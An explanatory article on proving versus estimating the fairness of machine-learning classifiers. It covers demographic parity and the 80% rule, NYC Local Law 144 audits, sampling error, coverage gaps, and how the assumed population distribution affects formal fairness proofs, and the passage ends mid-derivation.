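# Provable fairness guarantees for machine-learning models compared with fairness estimates from samples

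## What it means to prove or estimate that a model is fair

Algorithmic fairness research studies whether automated decisions treat different groups of people, or pairs of similar people, alike. Much of it deals with classifiers, machine-learning models that take a description of a person and return an answer such as "hire" or "do not hire". Auditors usually check a classifier by running it on a test sample, a set of records, and comparing how often members of each group get the favourable answer. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) objects that a test sample may not cover the whole population and so cannot guarantee that the model is fair. It proposes a method for proving fairness instead. The method works out what a neural network does to whole regions of possible inputs, which is called set-based analysis. It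 then weights those regions by a population distribution, which describes how likely each combination of features is in each group.

*Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) had already noted that using a concrete data set simplifies verification but leaves open whether the data set represents the population. Both papers differ from ordinary testing in where the inputs come from and how they calculate the probability. An auditor can change either one without the other. Even an exact calculation can be wrong about the population if the inputs don't represent it.

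### Definitions of fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that a decision should not depend on. Deleting it from the model's inputs is not enough to ensure this, because other features can act as proxies for it. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues give the example that a model can infer race from a postcode in an African-American neighbourhood.

Write M for the model, X for a person's features and A for the protected attribute. The acceptance rate of a group g is the probability that one of its members gets the favourable decision:

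Pr(M(X) = yes | A = g)

If 30 of every 100 women who apply get a job offer, the acceptance rate for women is 0.3. The demographic parity ratio divides one group's acceptance rate by the other's:

Pr(M(X) = yes | A = disadvantaged) / Pr(M(X) = yes | A = advantaged)

The employer in the example has a rate of 0.3 for women and 0.4 for men, so the ratio is 0.75. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) requires the ratio to reach a chosen threshold and gives 0.8 as a common choice. The employer fails this 0.8 threshold, which is known as the 80% rule.

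Equal opportunity restricts the comparison to people who deserve the favourable decision. Let Y = 1 mean that a person is in fact qualified. The requirement is then

Pr(M(X) = yes | Y = 1, A = disadvantaged) = Pr(M(X) = yes | Y = 1, A = advantaged)

In hiring, this means that a qualified woman has the same chance of an offer as a qualified man. Each side of the equation is a true positive rate, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures unfairness as the difference between the two. A model can satisfy equal opportunity and still violate demographic parity. Suppose half of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, and a model selects exactly the qualified people. Its true positive rate is 1 in both groups, but its demographic parity ratio is 0.6.

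Individual fairness compares two people instead of two rates. In the strict form used here, which some authors call dependency fairness, the model must give the same decision to any two people who differ only in the protected attribute:

M(x, a) = M(x, a′) for all features x and all attribute values a and a′

Under one definition of fairness, changing only "female" to "male" on an application must not change the hiring decision. Other definitions are broader. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) trace the idea to a 2012 formulation by Dwork and colleagues, in which the difference between two people's outcomes may not exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between their profiles. That version requires the auditor to choose how to measure the distance between people.

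### Where the 80% rule comes from

The 0.8 threshold comes from US employment guidelines that date from 1978 and were still among the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow exceptions for larger gaps that rest on small numbers and aren't statistically significant, or that arise when special recruiting has made a group's applicants "atypical of the normal pool". A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

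Passing or failing the four-fifths rule does not decide a lawsuit. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists have mistaken a regulator's rule of thumb for the law. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity. Watkins, McKenna and Chen also point out that the ratio changes if one counts refusals instead of acceptances. If 90% of men and 80% of women get an offer, the demographic parity ratio is 0.89, above the 0.8 threshold, but women are refused twice as often as men (20% against 10%).

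National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency plans to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not change the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, so employers would still have reason to compare acceptance rates. The verification literature uses 0.8 by convention, and an auditor can substitute another threshold without changing the method.

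### Why group fairness needs a population

The probabilities in the formulas for demographic parity and equal opportunity are defined only for a specific population, so a group-fairness claim is always about a model together with a population. Albarghouthi and colleagues observe that a mortgage program may be fair for one set of applicants and unfair for another. Watkins and colleagues note that when an auditor computes the ratio over a data set, the rows of that data set become the population, even if no one chose them for that purpose. Courts also argue over which population to use. In an example from Watkins and colleagues, a compliance team checking whether women are underrepresented among the firefighters who serve Brooklyn must decide whether to compare them with the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City.

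The dependence is easy to calculate for a small hiring program from Albarghouthi and colleagues. The program takes an applicant's college rank (lower is better) and years of experience as inputs, but not ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5.

In the simple population distribution paired with the program, college rank follows a bell curve with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and experience follows one with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. Minority applicants have five places added to their college rank. Experience minus rank therefore averages −15 in the majority and −20 in the minority, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2, in both groups. The chance of exceeding −5 is about 18.6% for majority applicants and 9.0% for minority applicants. The top-five clause barely changes these figures,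 because nearly everyone it covers also passes the other test. The demographic parity ratio is about 0.48, far below 0.8. If the gap in college rank were one place instead of five, the ratio would be about 0.88 and the same program would pass.

Individual fairness does not require a distribution of applicants. The hiring program satisfies it for every possible applicant because two people who differ only in ethnicity give it identical inputs. Boetius and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the definition because a developer can satisfy it trivially by withholding the protected attribute from the model. Other research has found that doing so is insufficient for fairness or even harmful.

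Making the groups' acceptance rates equal can violate individual fairness. Suppose the employer relaxed both tests by five for minority applicants, accepting college ranks up to 10 and differences above −10. Under the five-place population distribution, the two groups' acceptance rates would then be equal. But an applicant with 12 years of experience from the college ranked 20th would get the job only if they belonged to the minority.

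Models that do receive the protected attribute can violate the property. In tests reported in *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), a conventionally trained classifier violated individual fairness on more than 74% of instances from a law-school data set and about 3% of instances from census data.

### How a ReLU network divides its inputs

Set-based analysis is practical for some neural networks because their geometry is simple. The usual example is the ReLU network, which consists of rectified linear units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, with fixed weights, and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs it; otherwise the unit is off and outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its final score is a linear function of the inputs. The inputs that share a pattern satisfy a set of linear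 inequalities, one or more for each unit, so they form a polytope, a region with flat sides.

A network with two units is enough to see this. Let e be an applicant's years of experience and t a test score, and suppose the network hires when the following score is positive:

max(0, e − 5) + max(0, t − 5) − 2

If both units are off, the score is −2 and the network rejects the applicant. If only the first unit is on, it hires when e exceeds 7; if only the second is on, when t exceeds 7; and if both are on, when e + t exceeds 12. Each of these hiring conditions has a straight-line boundary in the plane of possible applicants. The acceptance region, the set of all inputs that get the favourable decision, consists of three flat-sided pieces.

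Larger networks work the same way in more dimensions, but analyzing them takes much more computation. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, although many may match no input. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues report that the number and complexity of their polytopes grow exponentially with model size.

### Access, soundness and completeness

An auditor who runs single records through a model needs only black-box access, the ability to send queries and see the answers. Finding the polytopes of a ReLU network requires white-box access, the ability to read its weights. The verification procedure of Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues also requires the weights, because it propagates sets of inputs through the network, although they confusingly write that it needs "only black box access to the trained model". The method can work without the training and test data. This helps when a company treats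 its data as confidential, but it does not help an outside auditor who can only query the model.

A verification method is sound if its "proved" answers are never wrong, given its assumptions, and every counterexample it reports is genuine. It is complete if it eventually proves or refutes every property it is meant to handle. Interval arithmetic, which uses lower and upper limits on each feature to calculate limits on the network's output, is sound but incomplete.

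The two-unit network shows why. A box is a region given by a lower and an upper limit on each feature, such as all applicants with e and t both between 4 and 8. In this box, each unit outputs between 0 and 3, so the score lies between −2 and 4. That range includes both refusals and offers, so the method can prove nothing about the box as a whole. Cutting it into smaller boxes helps. Where e is between 7.5 and 8, the first unit outputs at least 2.5, so the score is at least 0.5 and the network hires every applicant. Boetius and colleagues base their algorithm for probabilities on repeated cutting of this kind, and they prove that the algorithm is sound and, under mild conditions, complete.

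Sampling methods offer a weaker guarantee. Boetius and colleagues call a method "probably sound" if its proofs are valid only with a probability fixed in advance, such as 99.9%. An auditor can often make the remaining chance of error very small by drawing more records, but cannot eliminate it. Both sound and probably sound methods depend on their assumptions, which for group fairness include the population distribution. A certificate (a stated guarantee about a model) must therefore name both the distribution and the fairness property.

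### Sources of inputs and ways of calculating

The table sorts methods by where their inputs come from and by how they reach a result. The ordinary audit computes the demographic parity ratio over the rows of a test sample. The other methods combine the choices differently:

- LCIFR certifies a small region around each record, containing the person and similar counterparts.
- VeriFair draws single records from a population distribution.
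- FairSquare, the tool that Albarghouthi and colleagues built, bounds acceptance rates by adding up the probability of boxes.
- Themis tries inputs from across the input space and switches the protected attribute.
- Fairify proves individual fairness over the entire input space.

| Source of inputs | Estimated by running single records | Computed over regions |
|---|---|---|
| Test sample | Demographic parity ratio over the rows | LCIFR |
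| Population distribution | VeriFair | FairSquare |
| No population distribution | Themis | Fairify |

The bottom row needs a qualification, because Themis measures the share of discriminatory cases among the inputs it draws, which may include many combinations of features that no real person has. Vidal and Ferry class it as a testing tool, which searches for violations, whereas a verifier tries to prove that none exist.

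How much of the population a fairness result covers is separate from how certain the calculation is. VeriFair can account for people missing from a test sample if the population distribution gives them weight, but its answer holds only with high probability. FairSquare's bounds are certain for the distribution it receives. If an analyst fitted that distribution to a test sample with a coverage gap, meaning a part of the population that the sample contains too rarely or not at all, the proof can inherit the gap. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues estimated the distributions in their experiments from the input data, but noted that external demographic data could be used instead.

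## Estimating fairness from a test sample, and the people it misses

To estimate the demographic parity ratio from a test sample, an auditor sorts the records by group, calculates each group's acceptance rate and divides one rate by the other. New York City requires this kind of calculation under Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives a worked example in the regulation it issued under the law, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). In the example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 male applicants (48%) and 555 of 1,181 female applicants (47%), so the ratio is 0.979.

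These figures describe the 2,571 people in the sample. To draw conclusions about applicants in general, the auditor has to give each figure an interval, a range that probably contains the true value.

### Sampling error

Two samples from the same population rarely have exactly the same acceptance rate. Sampling error is the difference that chance produces between a sample's rate and the population's. Hoeffding's inequality limits it. Suppose that n records are independent random draws from a group, that p is the group's true acceptance rate and that r is the rate in the sample. Then, for any margin t,

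Pr(|r − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the half-width of a 95% interval:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ 1.36 / √n

The half-width is 0.136 with 100 records and about 0.014 with 10,000, so making the interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many records. The more common interval assumes that the error follows a bell curve. It is narrower, with a half-width of at most 0.98/√n, but it is only approximate and can be badly wrong in small groups. Hoeffding's interval is valid for every sample size and acceptance rate.

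A bound on the ratio of two rates relies on both rates lying within their intervals. Allowing each interval a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5% keeps the total chance of error at 5% or less, but widens each half-width to about 1.48/√n. The lowest plausible ratio is the bottom of the numerator's interval divided by the top of the denominator's. In the New York example, the ratio for women lies between 0.82 and 1.17, so the tool passes the 80% rule with 95% confidence if the records are random draws from the population the auditor cares about.

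### Coverage gaps

Collecting more records reduces sampling error but does nothing about a coverage gap if the new records come from the same source. Suppose a model accepts 50% of group A. Group B is 80% urban and 20% rural, and the model accepts 45% of its urban members and 10% of its rural members. The test sample has no rural members of group B. The auditor measures a ratio of 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, which passes the 80% rule. The true acceptance rate for group B is

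0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.38

so the true ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76, which fails.

The interval does not reveal the sampling bias. With 10,000 records per group, it runs from about 0.436 to 0.464 for group B and excludes the true rate of 0.38. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but the records come only from the urban part of the group, so the interval is valid only for the urban rate. With a million urban records, it would shrink to between 0.449 and 0.451, and its lower end would be even further from the true rate.

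An auditor who knows the size of the gap can still limit the damage. Let m be the share of the group that is missing from the sample, r the acceptance rate in the part that the sample covers, and q the unknown rate in the missing part. The group's true rate is (1 − m)r + mq. Since q must lie between 0 and 1,

(1 − m)r ≤ true rate ≤ (1 − m)r + m

This range has width m, however many records the auditor has. In the example, group B's rate is between 0.36 and 0.56, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12. The table shows the range for other missing shares, keeping the measured rates at 0.45 and 0.50 and ignoring sampling error.

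| Missing share of group B | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 1.23 |

Suppose the test sample misses people only from the disadvantaged group. If R is the measured ratio and m is the share of that group missing from the sample, the model is certain to pass the 80% rule only if (1 − m)R is at least 0.8, which means m is at most 1 − 0.8/R. For a measured ratio of 0.90, the missing share can be at most about 11%. Even for a perfect ratio of 1, it can be at most 20%.

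If group A also has a gap, with missing share k and measured rate s, the range becomes

(1 − m)r / ((1 − k)s + k) ≤ true ratio ≤ ((1 − m)r + m) / ((1 − k)s)

Sampling error widens the range further. With 10,000 records per group and no gap in group A, it grows from 0.72–1.12 to 0.68–1.18. These formulas all need a value for m, which can't be estimated from the sample, so the auditor must get it from another source, such as a census.

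### How many records a group needs

Even without a coverage gap, a sample may be too small to show a disparity. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, calculate how many records an auditor needs to detect a gap between two groups' rates. The auditor chooses the largest gap U to tolerate and the gap τ that the audit should be able to detect. For acceptance rates r₁ and r₂, each group's spread is σ = √(r(1 − r)). The smallest sufficient sample, over both groups together, is

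n = ((z₁ + z₂)(σ₁ + σ₂) / (τ − U))²

The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the auditor accepts. Singh and colleagues use 1.96, for a 5% chance of calling a fair model unfair, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size τ.

They apply the formula to a model that predicts whether people in a US census survey earn more than $50,000. The model makes the favourable prediction for 44.0% of white and 34.8% of Black respondents. Detecting that gap takes about 855 records if the auditor divides them between the groups in proportion to σ, which here means almost equally. Detecting the gap in true positive rates (79% against 68%) takes 1,379 records, because only people who actually earn more than $50,000 count towards those rates. Detecting a gap of only 0.003 on another metric takes 846,671 records.

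Black respondents make up about 6.6% of the survey data. If the auditor drew people at random without regard to race, they would need about 3,400 records in total instead of 855, according to the tutorial's more general formula, because a sample of 855 would contain too few Black respondents.

These numbers are for detecting any gap at all. The ratio in the income example is 0.79, and showing that a ratio so close to the 80% threshold is below it takes many more records. Replacing the difference r₁ − r₂ in the calculation with 0.8r₁ − r₂, which is positive when the model fails the 80% rule, shows that about 290,000 records are needed.

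A small sample will often miss a real disparity, so failing to detect a gap does not show that a model is fair. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing its own model might reverse the test and assume the model is unfair unless the data show otherwise.

### Small groups

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines attributes such as race, sex and age. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compare each group's acceptance rate with the rate for everyone else. If the group has n₁ records and the rest have n₂, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

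r₁ − r₂ ± 1.96 √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

In a tiny group this interval can be far too narrow. One test set of census records contained two girls under 18 in the race category "Other", and the interval for their group ran from −0.204 to −0.192. The model refused both girls, and when a model refuses everyone in a group, r₁ is 0 and the group's term under the square root disappears. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same records, gave the same interval because every resample of this group contained only refusals.

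Ferrara and colleagues therefore use a different calculation when there are fewer than 30 acceptances or fewer than 30 refusals, either inside the group or outside it. They begin with a flat prior, which treats every acceptance rate as equally likely, and update it with the counts. For the two girls, the resulting interval is −0.190 to 0.488, which includes zero, so the data do not show whether the model disadvantages them. For a group of 1,522 Black people in the same data, the two methods gave nearly identical intervals.

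Some groups are too small for a test to detect a disadvantage even if the model refuses every member. When the model refuses 30% of the population, the difference for a group of ten is statistically significant only if the model refuses at least six of them. At a refusal rate of 50%, it must refuse at least nine. At 90%, the difference is significant only if the group has at least 35 members and the model refuses them all. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range below such limits a "no-power zone".

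Comparing the measured difference with a fixed threshold gives unstable results for small groups. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, into training and test sets 20 times. For one small group, a threshold of 0.1 indicated unfairness in roughly half the splits, while their test gave the same answer every time. They also describe the four-fifths rule as a threshold of 0.2 on the difference between rates, but the rule concerns a ratio. Acceptance rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 0.05, which is within that threshold, but their ratio is 0.5, which is below four-fifths.

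A minimum group size does not necessarily solve the problem. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict reoffending from 4,652 records of young people in Catalonia, keeping 20% of the records for testing. They compared the accuracy of its risk scores across 41 overlapping groups, each with at least 100 test records. The estimates were still so uncertain that the researchers considered reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible. They could draw firmer conclusions about a depression model tested on about 160,000 people, in groups of at least 2,000. They conclude that representing groups broadly in the test set matters at least as much as representing them in the training set.

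### Using a result in another place

Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population before they calculate a sample size. If they cannot sample it at random, they should state their conclusions only for the population they did sample.

In the urban and rural example, if a share s of group B is rural and the model's acceptance rates stay the same, the ratio is 0.9 − 0.7s. The model therefore passes the 80% rule only if the rural share is at most one in seven. An audit in a city where 5% of group B is rural would correctly find a ratio of about 0.87. A lender that relied on that audit in a region where the share is 20% would be using a model that fails the 80% rule there, even though the model had not changed.

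Combining data from several places or jobs can hide bias in one of them. Suppose two employers each use a hiring tool on 100 men and 100 women. The tool selects 60 men and 40 women at the first employer, and 40 men and 60 women at the second. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is exactly 1 in the combined data but 0.67 at the first employer. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that AI hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

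### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. DCWP's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, gives its effective date as 5 July 2023. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

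The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use, which may come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on other employers' records only if it has contributed its own. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the law defines as any data that are not historical. The summary must then explain why historical data were not used and describe where the test data came from. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, adds that the agency has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data.

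The rules allow gaps in coverage. An employer may limit the historical data to one region or period, though the audit should explain the limit. Employers that combine their records need not have used the tool for the same type of job. The law also applies only when a tool assesses people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion. If an employer uses software to decide whom to invite to apply, the people who aren't invited never enter the screening tool's historical data.

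An auditor may exclude a category from the impact-ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes this as consistent with the EEOC's federal guidelines. The summary must still give the reason for excluding the category, its size, and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

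In DCWP's worked example with 2,571 applicants, Native American or Alaska Native women are the only one of 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity to fall below 0.8, with a ratio of 0.789. Because they make up only 17 of the applicants (0.7%), the auditor may exclude them, which would leave no combination below 0.8. There is a statistical case for excluding them, because the tool selected seven of the 17, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

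But a percentage is a poor test of whether a category is large enough. An audit of 100,000 applicants could exclude a category of 1,900 people, which is enough to detect many disparities. In another of DCWP's examples, with 168 applicants, the auditor must include two categories of four people each because four is 2.4% of the total. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, so their ratio was 1.00. If half of all such men would score above the median, a random group of four would include three or more who did so 31% of the time.

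The auditor's calculations also leave out people of unknown sex or race, of whom the tool assessed 250 in the larger example. DCWP does not allow auditors to infer the missing details, but an auditor can still work out how much these people could change the results. Even with the least favourable split of the 250 between men and women, and with the tool selecting all the men and none of the women, the ratio for women would be about 0.81. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84 in the example, but it would fall below 0.8 if just 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected.

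The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no particular action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems in handling complaints. This may be changing, since DCWP has gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner, and algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

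### Ways to repair a sample

The most direct remedy is stratified collection, which means drawing a chosen number of people at random from each part of the population. In the urban and rural example, the model passes the 80% rule only if it accepts at least 20% of the rural members of group B. Suppose the auditor collects 200 rural records and finds an acceptance rate of 10%. Hoeffding's half-width is 0.096, so the rural rate is below 20% with 95% confidence. If the auditor treats the other two rates as exact, these records show that the model fails, which no number of urban records could do. But the auditor has to know in advance that living in a rural area matters, because stratifying only by race or sex would leave the gap in place.

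Reweighting corrects a sample that contains too few people of some kind. The auditor weights each record by its category's share of the population divided by that category's share of the sample. If 5% of the group B records were rural instead of 20%, each rural record would get a weight of 4 and each urban record a weight of about 0.84. The unweighted acceptance rate would be 0.43, which passes, and the reweighted rate would be the correct 0.38. This assumes that the rural people in the sample resemble those outside it.

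The method becomes less reliable as the sample contains fewer rural records. With only five among 10,000, each has a weight of 400, and there is a 59% chance that the model refuses all five. With none, the weight is undefined, because it is 0.2 divided by zero. If the auditor drops the empty category and rescales the remaining weights, the estimate returns to 0.45 and the model passes again.

Ferrara and colleagues encountered empty groups. The COMPAS data contained no Asian women under 25, and in other data sets, some random splits left some groups with no test records. With a flat prior and no records, the 95% interval for a group's acceptance rate runs from 2.5% to 97.5%. This width correctly reflects the lack of data, but the interval appears only if the auditor has listed the group. A test that compares group B as a whole with group A does not reveal that group B's rural members are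 missing.

Pooling fills gaps with information from other groups or other data. Ferrara and colleagues tried basing the prior on the outcomes recorded in the training set. At one setting, this narrowed the interval for the two girls under 18 from [−0.190, 0.488] to [−0.236, 0.037]. The narrower interval is only as reliable as the training data, which came from the same source as the test set and could have the same gaps. Singh and colleagues leave open how to share information between groups when an audit covers many of them.

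An auditor who borrows a rate from another group may also assume what the audit is supposed to test. Suppose group A is 20% rural too, and the model accepts 40% of its rural members and 52.5% of its urban members, which gives the same 50% overall. If the auditor used the 40% figure for the missing rural members of group B, they would estimate group B's rate at 0.44 and the ratio at 0.88. The model would pass because the auditor had assumed that it accepts rural members of both groups at the same rate.

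Demographic parity depends only on the model's decisions, not on whether they were correct. An auditor who can query the model can therefore submit made-up rural applicants to find out how it treats the people missing from the sample. The auditor also needs a population distribution, because made-up records don't show how common each kind of applicant is.

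## Choosing the population distribution and allowing for errors in it

Under a given population distribution, let p_g(x) be the probability that a member of group g has the features x. The group's acceptance rate is the total probability of everyone the model accepts:

Pr(M(X) = yes | A = g) = Σ p_g(x), over all x in the acceptance region

For features that vary continuously, such as age, an integral replaces the sum. The acceptance region depends only on the model, and p_g depends only on the population. Group sizes do not appear in the formula, so an auditor can check demographic parity without knowing them. Checking equal opportunity takes more information, because the auditor needs a distribution for the qualified members of each group, and therefore data on who is qualified.

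### Why separate averages are not enough

The distribution has to describe combinations of features. The two-unit network from earlier hires an applicant with e years of experience and a test score of t when max(0, e − 5) + max(0, t − 5) exceeds 2. Suppose half of a group's applicants have 4 years of experience and half have 6.5, and that half have a test score of 4 and half have 6.5. The network hires only the applicants with both 6.5 years of experience and a test score of 6.5.

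If the experienced applicants also have the high scores, the acceptance rate is 50%. If experience and scores are unrelated, it is 25%. If the experienced applicants all have low scores, it is zero. The average and spread of each feature are the same in all three cases, so an auditor who compared two such groups one feature at a time would find no difference, even if the demographic parity ratio were 0.5 or lower.

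Listing every combination becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Auditors therefore use forms of distribution that need fewer numbers, and each assumes something about how the features are related.

### Where the data can come from

Census and survey records include people who never applied to the company that uses the model. Records of individuals also show which features occur together. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) uses data sets with millions of US census records from 2015 to 2021, which allow comparisons between states. But residents may differ from applicants, and a census covers only the questions on its form, so it can't supply the distribution of a video-interview score or a bank's internal payment history.

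Published demographic studies are easier to obtain than individual records, but their tables often cover only one or two features at a time. If a share p of a group has long experience and a share q has high test scores, the share with both can be anywhere from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q). If p and q are both one half, the two-unit network's acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

A company's records contain exactly the features that the model uses, in the combinations that occurred, but they leave out people who had no contact with the company. An auditor can combine sources, for example by taking the share of people in each age and region group from a census and estimating the other features within each group from company records. This corrects the shares, but the auditor still has to guess the other features for any group with no company records.

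### Forms of distribution

The simplest form of population distribution treats all features as independent. Ten yes/no features then need only ten probabilities per group, but the distribution cannot represent any relationship between them.

A Bayesian network puts the features in order and lets the probability of each depend on a few earlier ones. If each of the ten features depends on at most two others, the network needs at most 40 probabilities. It represents the relationships its designer included and treats the rest as absent.

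A mixture divides the population into types, each with a weight and its own simple distribution. It can represent a group of, say, students and retired people, whereas a single bell curve would put most of the probability at ages where the group has few members. If the mixture has too few types, it can merge a small subgroup into a larger one.

A generative model is usually a neural network that learns from real records to produce artificial ones. It can capture complicated relationships, but its assumptions are hard to inspect, and it can produce records that no real person could have. Many generative models also provide samples but no formula for p_g(x), so an auditor cannot use them to calculate the exact probability of a region.

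*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) includes the code for several distributions used to test FairSquare. In the distribution with independent features, capital gains follow a bell curve with a mean of about $1,078 and a standard deviation of about $7,385. This gives 44% of people negative capital gains, even though capital losses are a separate feature. The mean and standard deviation may match the data, but a bell curve is the wrong shape for a quantity that cannot be negative.

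Their Bayesian network draws a person's sex, then draws capital gains from a distribution for that sex, with a mean of about $568 for women and $1,329 for men. The distributions for age, education and capital losses depend on sex and on whether the capital gain is above a cutoff. A second version of the network adds the constraint that a person's age can't be less than their education value, which rises with schooling. If it is, the program raises the age to match. This changes about 2% of the people it generates.

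### When the distribution decides the verdict

Albarghouthi and colleagues tested 13 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They asked FairSquare to prove or refute that women's rate of high-salary decisions was more than 0.85 times men's, using each of the three distributions. The results depended heavily on the distribution:

| Population distribution | Fair | Unfair | Undecided |
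|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Bayesian network with constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |

One of the models was DT4, a decision tree with four conditions. FairSquare proved the same tree fair with independent features and unfair with both Bayesian networks. None of the decision trees in the benchmark uses a person's sex as an input.

A simpler program, which gives a high salary to anyone with capital gains above $7,000, shows how this can happen. With independent features, about 21% of women and 21% of men qualify, so the ratio is 1. With the Bayesian network, 9.6% of women and 24.8% of men qualify, so the ratio is 0.39.

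If all features are independent of sex, the ratio is 1 for any model that does not read sex, so a certificate based on this assumption would be correct but useless. Albarghouthi and colleagues therefore call this case trivial and use it as a baseline. Treating features as independent of one another within each group is a weaker assumption, because each feature can have a different distribution for women and men.

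Five models were fair under all three distributions. Two of them had been modified to favour women, one by moving the cutoff for a high salary and the other by giving women a 15% chance of having a low-salary decision reversed.

Weighting every combination of features equally, as an auditor with no population data might do, is also a choice of distribution. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues measured how much their networks' decisions depended on race, both with an estimated distribution and by volume, which gives equal weight to regions of equal size. For small networks trained on census data, the average was 0.039 with the estimated distribution and 0.293 by volume. For those trained on COMPAS, it was 0.155 with the estimated distribution and 0.089 by volume. Equal weighting is therefore not a cautious default, because it can make a model look either worse or better.

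### Distributions fitted to the same records

The main objection to replacing a test sample with a population distribution is that the distribution often comes from the same data. Albarghouthi and colleagues derived all three of their distributions from the data set they used to train the models. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues estimated theirs from data sets, one of which had only 2,363 records. Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to the data in MiniACSIncome, their benchmark for income prediction.

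In the urban and rural example, a distribution fitted in this way would give rural members of group B a probability of zero, and an exact calculation would produce the same wrong ratio of 0.90 as the test sample. If the test sample itself is used as the population distribution, with each of its n records given a probability of 1/n, the ratio proved for that distribution is the same as the one an ordinary audit would report.

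Smoother distributions do not solve the problem. If a company has records only of people under 60, a bell curve fitted to their ages will give some probability to older people, but that probability depends on the shape of the curve and not on any data about older people.

A defender of the method can reply that the assumption is written down, so other people can check and replace it. Anyone who reads the FairSquare code can discover the negative capital gains. An auditor can compare the stated probability of a rural member of group B with a census. A regulator who disagrees with the distribution can substitute another one, and the auditor doesn't need to analyze the model again if they have a list of the regions it accepts.

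This is an advantage over an unexplained test sample only if someone has outside data and uses them. Checking one feature at a time would reveal a wrong share of rural people, but all three distributions in the two-unit example would pass. The auditor therefore also needs data on the combinations of features that affect the model's decisions.

### How much error a guarantee tolerates

An auditor can calculate how wrong a population distribution may be before a fairness proof stops applying. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of people:

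δ(P, Q) = max |P(S) − Q(S)|, over all sets S

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set S. It equals the share of people one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If a group's true and assumed distributions are at most δ apart, the group's true acceptance rate differs from the calculated rate by at most δ, because the acceptance region is one of the sets S.

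Let a be the calculated rate for the advantaged group and b the rate for the disadvantaged group, with errors of at most δ_A and δ_B in their distributions. In the worst case, the first rate is really a + δ_A and the second is b − δ_B. The model is certain to pass the 80% rule if

b − δ_B ≥ 0.8(a + δ_A)

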